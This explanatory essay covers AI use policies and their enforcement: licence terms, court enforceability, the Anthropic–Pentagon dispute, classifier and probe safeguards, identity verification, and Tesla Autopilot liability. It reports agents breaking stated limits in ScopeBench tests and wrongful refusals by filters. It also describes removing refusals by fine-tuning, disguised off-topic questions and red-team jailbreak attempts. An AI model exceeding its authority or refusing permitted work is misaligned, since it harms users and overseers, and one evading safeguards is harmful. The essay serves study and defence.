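Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's policy banned military uses, and the company said this use was unauthorised. But Meta could not cut off access by closing an account, and an American company would probably have been unable to enforce a licence against a Chinese military institute. Soon afterwards, Meta announced an exception to the ban that would allow US national security agencies and their contractors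 to use Llama.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) restrict how a model may be used and require anyone who shares it, or a modified version of it, to include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user. The BigScience research project used one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a similar licence that year. An attachment to the licence lists forbidden uses, including medical advice and fully automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights. About 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

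Standard wording saves developers from reading a new licence for every model, but the terms can be lost each time someone passes a model on. If one person posts the weights without the licence, people who download that copy may never have agreed to anything. The original developer could still act against the person who posted the copy, if it could find them.

Developers also build some of their policies into the model through training. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid illicit activities, hateful content and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice, categories that correspond to the model's use policy. The downloaded model keeps these refusals, but a person who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

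Meta moved towards hosted models in 2026. In April it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights and offered selected partners a private preview, which Fortune (2026) described as even more closed than rivals' paid models. It has since released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Meta still cannot recall the copies of Llama that people already have.

### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

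Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reported that users often broke such terms, and that model developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction.

An ordinary software licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so a user who violates its conditions may be infringing copyright. American copyright requires a human author. People write the training code, but an automated process sets the model's weights, so Henderson and Lemley think that the weights, like most of the model's outputs, are probably not copyrightable. If so, the developer has no copyright to license, and a user who breaks the terms does not infringe copyright by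 doing so.

The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it, not someone who got the weights from a third party. Even if the user did agree, federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that is in substance a copyright claim. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics website Genius's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics, because copyright law already governed the copying. Henderson and Lemley also find that the laws against hacking and against bypassing copy protection give developers only limited help.

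They consider clauses that stop customers from building competing models the weakest, and responsible-use clauses somewhat stronger. They also think it would often be good for the terms to fail, since companies could otherwise use them to deter safety researchers and competitors. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

An older case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, supports a reply to the argument about contracts. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone database. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but held that the buyer had agreed to the licence and was bound by it. Similarly, a company's promise not to make hiring decisions without human review restricts how the company uses the model and has little to do with copying, so copyright law is less likely to override it. Other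 appeals courts have been less receptive to contract claims, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

Case law on open-source software supports a second, weaker reply. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that someone who ignored the conditions of a free software licence could be liable for copyright infringement. A developer that convinced a court that copyright covers its weights could try the same argument, which would work even against people who had never agreed to a contract. But the conditions in *Jacobsen* concerned copying and modifying the software. Two years later, in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Cheating in the game did not involve one, and using Llama to give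 unlicensed medical advice arguably wouldn't either.

Developers may also struggle to recover damages for misuse. A developer that gives its model away will find it hard to show that the misuse caused it a loss, and a hosted provider may have capped the damages it can recover at a year's fees. An injunction would be more useful, but the developer must first find out who is misusing the model.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest for downloadable weights, especially once they have been passed on several times. It matters less for hosted models, where the provider can stop the service and let the customer decide whether to sue. The terms also influence people who never end up in court, because a hospital's or bank's lawyers will usually tell it to follow a contract it has signed, even if they doubt one clause. Providers may want the terms partly for their own protection. Lawyers quoted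 by Bloomberg Government see OpenAI's rules on professional advice as an attempt to shift responsibility to users. How useful that defence is depends on how courts divide fault.

### What surveys have found

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models catalogued the policies of 10 leading developers in 2023. All 10 published which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited, according to the center's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The researchers noted that developers chose for themselves which dangerous uses to prohibit, which helps explain why the lists differ.

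The largest developers now publish more about their enforcement procedures. Anthropic identifies the team responsible and lists the possible penalties, from a warning to loss of access. OpenAI lets users appeal. On its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers, promises to notify users of confirmed violations, and explains how to appeal a restriction. These improvements cover only three companies, all of which host their best models, so they can't be compared directly with the survey of 10.

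None of the three pages gives the number of violations found or estimates how many go undetected, so a reader can learn what happens to customers Google catches but not how likely Google is to catch them. Enforcement depends on classifiers, account reviews and bans, and any evidence of how well it works has to come from those.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The department could harm Anthropic more than Anthropic could harm the department by withdrawing Claude.

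Anthropic's terms for federal buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, require agencies to follow the Usage Policy. Taken literally, the current policy would rule out much military work, since it bans software for targeting weapons and the use of Claude for battlefield management. But Anthropic may agree different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The two sides were arguing about which restrictions a tailored contract had to keep.

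In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

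Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on February 26. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered data, including some the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. On weapons, he wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to work without human oversight, and offered to help the department with research to improve them. The weapons exception is the closest thing in the dispute to an operational design domain, because Anthropic was refusing a use for which it lacked evidence that the model would perform acceptably.

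The department replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a serious point, because elected officials answer for military decisions and a commander can't renegotiate a contract during an attack. It is harder to see why the department could not accept a ban on things it did not plan to do. One possible reason is that it did not want Anthropic to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or "fully" autonomous.

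Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. The formal notice followed in early March, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

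On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the department could simply stop using Claude if it distrusted it. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Both decisions dealt with what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and left open whether the military has to obey a use limit that it has signed.

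OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of February 27. It agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The limits it described were much like Anthropic's, and the main difference seems to be that OpenAI tied them to existing laws and department policies, while Anthropic wanted limits that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved, which would give it some way to check compliance.

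OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires the company's approval for national security uses. It requires approved customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and refers them to OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's policy of the same month keeps its bans on weapons targeting and on tracking people without their consent, and its clause allowing tailored government contracts. Each company can grant exceptions to its published policy, so an outsider would have to read the contract to know what a military customer may do with the company's models.

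## How providers and deployers enforce use limits on general-purpose models

A provider can enforce its use policy only if it can detect violations. Providers and deployers therefore check requests at several points. The provider trains the model to refuse some requests, the deployer gives the model instructions, and automatic filters screen users' messages and the model's replies. Software and staff later look for suspicious patterns in an account's activity, and the provider can close the account.

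### One request through the layers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a user's request for a working program to exploit a published security flaw in the web software React Server Components. The request is hard to judge from its wording, because a security engineer who wants to check that a repair works could type exactly the same words as a thief who might want to break into unrepaired sites.

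Developers train a model to refuse certain kinds of request, and the model applies that training to whatever text it receives. In OpenAI's example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 may decline to write an exploit for a piece of software and offer safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions of it. The model can take earlier messages into account, so a user who has described a plan to steal data should get less help. But the model can't check a claim such as "I'm testing my own server".

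A deployer can use the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, to supply some of the facts the model lacks. A security firm that lets only its own staff log in can tell the model that its users are professionals. The model can't check this, but the provider at least has a contract with the firm. Deployers also set their own limits in the system prompt, though models don't always follow them.

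Input and output classifiers are separate filters that score the user's message and the model's reply, and block whichever scores too high. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), such filters are instructed to judge only the last message or the last reply. A filter used this way may miss a request whose purpose is clear only from the rest of the conversation. Some newer classifiers process the reply together with the conversation, but they still have no information about what the user did last week or in another account.

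Providers can review account histories to catch misuse that checks on single exchanges miss. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough. A history can also reveal a stolen password, for example if an insurance company's account is suddenly used to request exploits. But by the time a provider suspends an account, the user has already received some answers.

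Determined users sometimes get round these safeguards, but ordinary requests can also get past them, because the fact that decides whether a use is permitted may not appear in any conversation. Anthropic's policy requires human review when a recruiter asks Claude to rank 40 applicants, but that review happens after the conversation. If the company instead rejected the bottom 30 automatically, the request, the reply and the account history could all look the same.

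### When two checks miss the same requests

Suppose users make 1,000 forbidden requests, and two checks screen them, one that misses 10% and one that misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the weaker check misses 20 of the 100 requests that get past the stronger one, so 2% of the total get through. But if the weaker check misses all 100, then 10% get through, the same as with the stronger check alone.

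Developers can reduce the overlap between checks by combining ones that use different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that combines a linear probe with an external classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The external classifier is a separate language model that reads the conversation. On a set of attempts to get round the safeguards, the scores of the probe and a small external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers. The probe and that small classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

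All these checks still depend on the same conversation. If a request is forbidden only because the user doesn't own the server, or because no doctor will read the answer, every check lacks the fact it needs. The checks will tend to miss the same requests, so the result will be closer to 10% than to 2%.

### Block rates and wrongful refusals

In the Anthropic system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed the activations. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, the pieces of words in which a model writes, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

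$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the external classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries were presumably forbidden, so wrongful refusals would make up at most 0.05% of traffic, or up to 500 refusals a day for a service that receives a million queries a day.

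Wrongful refusals seem to have been more common in the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The two papers' rates aren't directly comparable, since one counts conversations and the other queries. In the later paper's comparison of the two designs, the older one refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new design probably accounts for only a small part of the apparent improvement.

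The evidence on forbidden requests comes from red-teamers, who tried to defeat the safeguards and get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts against the new design, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. If the new design were no better, the expected number would be about 3.7, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. The result suggests an improvement but doesn't establish it. Other attempts may also have partly succeeded, because smaller leaks don't count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

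Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, though outside groups also tested versions of the system. Outsiders can't inspect the flagged traffic to see how many refusals were justified, and even Anthropic can't count the forbidden requests that every check missed. The results concern weapons, where a request for detailed instructions is forbidden for almost everyone. Readers can't infer from them how well a classifier would enforce a rule on hiring or medical advice, where permission depends on what the customer does with the answer.

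Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity are much broader. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that the company is still trying to reduce wrongful blocks on secure coding. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Anthropic's coding tool blocked a harmless question. Helton applied for verified access and got it a few days later. One account can't show how common such blocks are, but it does illustrate how a filter that restricts a whole subject can block harmless questions.

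### Keeping a bank's help desk to banking

Deployers often want much narrower limits than providers do. Most questions that a bank's help desk shouldn't answer are harmless, such as those about a recipe or a child's homework. The provider's classifiers screen for dangerous content, so they will let these questions through.

The bank still has reasons to refuse, since it may have tested the assistant only on questions about accounts and cards. In regulated work, even a correct answer can cause trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, answering could breach regulations or professional norms.

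The simplest way to keep an assistant on topic is to list the permitted subjects in the system prompt. A deployer can also add an off-topic detector, which checks each question before the assistant answers. One kind turns the question into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how far they are from the numbers for on-topic examples, much as some out-of-distribution detectors do with images. Another kind is a small language model trained on questions labelled as on or off topic.

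*Fence* (2026) tested a detector of the second kind on 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries. It was right 76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% it would have scored by answering "on topic" every time. Macro F1 is a fairer measure because it gives equal weight to performance on each class. The trained detector scored 0.66, against 0.45 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.2. Its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly rejected about 24 on-topic ones. A bank would probably find that too unreliable to use as its only check.

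*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep to an assigned role without a separate detector. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank help desk and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the role, the permitted and forbidden behaviour, and what to say when refusing. Every assistant got 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones in each language. The off-topic questions were exam questions in subjects such as astronomy and law. The researchers asked them once plainly and once reworded to look like part of the assistant's job.

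If A is the percentage of legitimate questions the model answers and R is the average of its two refusal rates, the overall score is

$$S=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
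| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

The overall score gives disguised questions as much weight as plain ones, which may not suit a bank whose customers have little reason to disguise their questions. Such a bank might prefer Qwen-3 to Mistral, even though Qwen-3 scored lower, because Mistral refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. Exam questions are also an easy test of whether a model can recognize where a subject ends. A real customer is more likely to ask whether to pay off a mortgage early, which is close to the bank's business but may count as financial advice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have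 since released better ones.

When the researchers reworded exam questions as bank business, five open models' accuracy fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. A user who disguises an off-topic question to get it answered may therefore get a worse answer than a general assistant would give.

Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions varied widely with the length of the system prompt. It refused 18% with only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 85% with six, and 71% with all eight. It refused no more than 5% of disguised off-topic questions at any prompt length.

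Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt before answering. Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of legitimate ones. The same reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 (27B) answered from 74% to 37%. It helped Mistral in English, but in Hindi the share of legitimate questions Mistral answered fell from 67% to 19%. A bank would have to test such a change on its own model and in every language its customers use.

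Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for other disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% for plain off-topic ones. Starting a new conversation after such a slip might help, but the deployer has to detect the slip first.

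Stricter filters can refuse a valid question because it contains an out-of-scope word. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's academic policy assistant that checks scope before, during and after it writes an answer. To address wrongful refusals, the assistant searches for related material it may discuss and offers the student a reworded question.

Later tests use finer grades and more complicated rules. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) uses a language model to grade each reply as full adherence, partial deviation or clear breach. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests chatbots on combinations of an organisation's policies, and reports that even strong annotators find the replies hard to judge. Its error estimates also vary with the judging model, so small differences between chatbots in such tests may mean little.

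Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can do more than they were authorized to do. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks, with and without stated limits. Depending on the model, agents broke the limits in 13.3% to 65.6% of the runs that had them. Automatic checks alone found violations in only 4.4% to 32.2% of those runs, and a judge that read the full record found the rest. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent that exceeds its authority has broken the terms on which the user delegated the task, even if no harm results. A test that counts only harm would therefore also miss some violations.

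### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic reports that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025). The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), then doubled to 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it reached 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

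These totals don't show how much misuse there was. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported regions, and Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) gives being under 18 as another reason. The published total isn't broken down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were banned for fraud, for example, or because the user was under 18. The total also counts accounts, and one person may have several. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more users.

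Appeals provide some evidence of wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of wrongful bans may lie between these figures, because some wrongly banned users don't appeal, but those who do probably have better cases than those who don't. In the second half of 2024, overturned bans equaled about 4% of appeals. The increase could mean that bans have become less accurate or that reviewers have become more lenient.

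### Checking who is asking

A provider can avoid some wrongful refusals by verifying who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, a verified defender who asks for an exploit gets a working one. If the user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website, it declines and offers other checks. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will run the exploit for a smaller group of approved users, and in OpenAI's demonstration it broke into a test service.

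Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which the company introduced in October 2026:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
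| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their business registration, and those that want to run break-in tests must also provide further evidence, such as testers' professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

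A stolen account with these privileges could do more damage than an ordinary one, so both companies also require stronger login security. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026 to start using a hardware security key, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't meet the login requirements go back to ordinary access.

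An identity check doesn't show who owns the server that a verified user wants to attack. OpenAI requires that users own or operate the system, or have explicit permission to test it. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Both rules rely on the user's word, though users have more to lose by lying once their identity has been verified. Similarly, in medicine, a provider could check a doctor's licence, but that wouldn't show whether the doctor read the model's answer before a patient acted on it.

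There is good evidence that access helps defenders. Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations its strongest cyber models. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This shows what defenders would have lost under a total block, but not how well the identity checks keep criminals out. Outsiders can't measure how many verified users misuse their access.

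### The privacy objection

To find patterns across an account, a provider has to keep conversations and let software, and sometimes staff, examine them. Many businesses object because their conversations contain other people's secrets. A law firm may enter privileged documents and a drug company safety reports, and strict rules can govern who may see either. The clients and patients named in these documents usually have no say in whether a provider keeps them. A company that lets another vendor store such data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

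Identity checks add to the objection because they can link a person's questions to a passport. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes verified access as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance to get fewer filters.

Anthropic replies that it can't detect misuse spread over time without keeping data, so it introduced 30-day retention with its model Claude Fable 5. It says it never trains models on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also argues that monitoring protects customers, since criminals have used stolen company credentials to misuse its models.

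After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

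Warning the customer should work well against a thief with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is less effective if the customer is breaking the rules, because the warning then goes to the rule-breaker. The listed signals also don't cover a company's practice of rejecting job applicants without human review.

### Where enforcement runs out

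Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep the customer's conversations. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider can't look back through past conversations for patterns. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new safeguards were ready. Its programme for verified cyber users normally requires data retention, but organisations with an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use it with zero retention for internal work. Those customers have weaker filters, and Anthropic has no stored history to review, so it relies heavily on the initial vetting.

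A provider's filters may still work when another company resells access to its model. Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude among other models, tells users that blocks come directly from Anthropic's service, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Cursor isn't a party to Anthropic's verification programme and takes on no obligations under it, so users who want reduced safeguards have to apply to Anthropic themselves.

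Account history is harder to obtain through a reseller. Verified users on Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. On Amazon Bedrock, verified access has to wait for the new safeguards. Anthropic also restricts what verified customers may resell, to avoid lowering its safeguards for people it hasn't checked. These customers need separate approval to use the programme's reduced safeguards in work for their own clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let those clients prompt the model directly.

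When users download a model's weights, the provider can't rely on filters or account history, and users can train away the model's refusals. A deployer who wants to enforce limits still can and, unlike a hosted customer, can do so by adjusting the model's internal activations. Lei and colleagues used this method to raise a small Qwen model's score as a bank help desk from 54 to 71. But the deployer can remove the adjustment at any time without the provider knowing.

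## How courts divide fault after misuse

When someone gets hurt because a user took a system outside its validated conditions, the user has often ignored an instruction that the maker did not enforce. American courts can hold both responsible. A jury decides whether the product was defective and whether the defect helped cause the injury, then splits the fault by percentage.

### When a design is defective

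Product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A car with a badly welded bracket has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the maker's own plans. Cases about Tesla's Autopilot are mostly about design. The software does what Tesla's engineers intended, but the plaintiffs argue that they should have designed it differently.

Florida courts judge a design by two tests, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the main Autopilot case. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect when someone uses it as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable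 risks, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

Foreseeable misuse counts against the maker under both tests. A ladder maker knows that some people will stand on the top step whatever the label says, so a jury can ask whether the ladder should stay upright when they do. Similarly, a car manual that limits a feature to highways doesn't settle who is responsible when drivers use it on other roads. If the maker knows that many drivers do this, it can foresee the risk and may have to design against it. Tesla's cars record a good deal of this misuse.

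Florida law doesn't make a manufacturer liable to everyone its product might injure. In 2022, a state appeals court rejected a claim against the makers of a computer-dusting spray after a driver inhaled it to get high and crashed.

### Splitting the damages

Under comparative fault, the jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. What that percentage is worth depends on who is suing and in which state. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $10 million and finds a driver 67% at fault and the carmaker 33%:

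| Who sues the carmaker | State's rule | Carmaker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Injured bystander | Each party owes only its own share | $3.3 million |
| Injured bystander | Any party at fault can owe the full sum | Up to $10 million |
| Injured driver | The driver's own share comes off the award | $3.3 million |
| Injured driver | A driver who is mostly at fault gets nothing | $0 |

In Florida, each party at fault generally owes only its own share of the damages. Until 2023, an injured driver there could recover some damages even if mostly to blame. Under a law passed that year, a person who is more than 50% at fault usually recovers nothing.

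A driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, so Tesla can owe nothing under this rule even where a jury would put a third of the blame on its design. A bystander's claim is a greater risk to Tesla because the bystander is usually not at fault.

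### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing by a Chevrolet Tahoe parked off the end of Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home from his office, about 100 miles away, in a Tesla Model S he had owned for three months.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes Card Sound Road as having two undivided lanes, several curves and hardly any lighting. McGee had Autopilot on. Its cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on this kind of road, so he overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while the car kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake.

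McGee was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. The Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

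McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him 11 seconds to react.

In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, a penalty called a strikeout. At the time, a driver could end a lockout by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive, and McGee often did. On the last drive, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have triggered another strikeout.

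### What the judge left to the jury

McGee settled with the victims' side for an undisclosed sum. The suit against Tesla continued, and Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide it without a trial. A judge can do that only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

In June 2025 Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury hear the claims about design and warnings. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she thought a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective because drivers could engage it on roads it was not designed for, such as Card Sound Road, or because it did too little to make sure they paid attention.

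The first theory was based largely on Tesla's software allowing use on roads like this one, even though its manual ruled them out. Tesla had also not replied to the NTSB's recommendation to enforce such limits.

Some of the evidence also favored Tesla. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely and for stopping at signs, even with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, and that a geofence would not have kept him from accelerating.

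### Whose $42.6 million?

On August 1, 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

News reports gave different figures for the compensatory damages, the part of an award that makes up for the victims' losses. Insurance Journal reported awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which come to $42.6 million. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* gave a total of $129 million, of which Tesla would pay $43 million. The figures on the verdict form, which Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) sets out, show how these fit together:

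| Claim | Full damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The $42.6 million is therefore Tesla's share. The judgment orders Tesla to pay that sum plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million, which news outlets round to $242 million or $243 million. Tesla does not owe McGee's 67%, which comes to $86.43 million. The jury set the punitive damages to punish Tesla for its own conduct, so McGee's fault did not reduce them.

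Before the verdict, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the award, according to Fortune (2025). After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn it, order a new trial or cut the award. She declined in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

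### The appeal on liability

To win its appeal, Tesla has to persuade the court that no reasonable jury could have found for the plaintiffs, or that errors made the trial unfair.

One of Tesla's main arguments is that geofencing was not normal in 2019. Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that more than 70 models then offered driver assistance and that only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. The CT6 was designed for hands-free driving, while Autopilot required hands on the wheel. Industry guidance also left drivers of Level 2 cars to decide where to use the system. The Chamber of Commerce argues that ordinary buyers therefore had no reason to expect a Tesla to restrict where they could use Autopilot.

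This argument is fairly strong under the consumer-expectations test, since buyers form their expectations partly from the other cars on sale. But advertising also shapes those expectations. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a video with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, though he recalled watching videos of people driving Teslas without using their hands.

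Industry custom helps Tesla less under the risk-utility test. Florida law requires jurors to consider the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product was made, and the CT6 shows that a geofence was technically possible. An industry can also be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though most other tugs had none.

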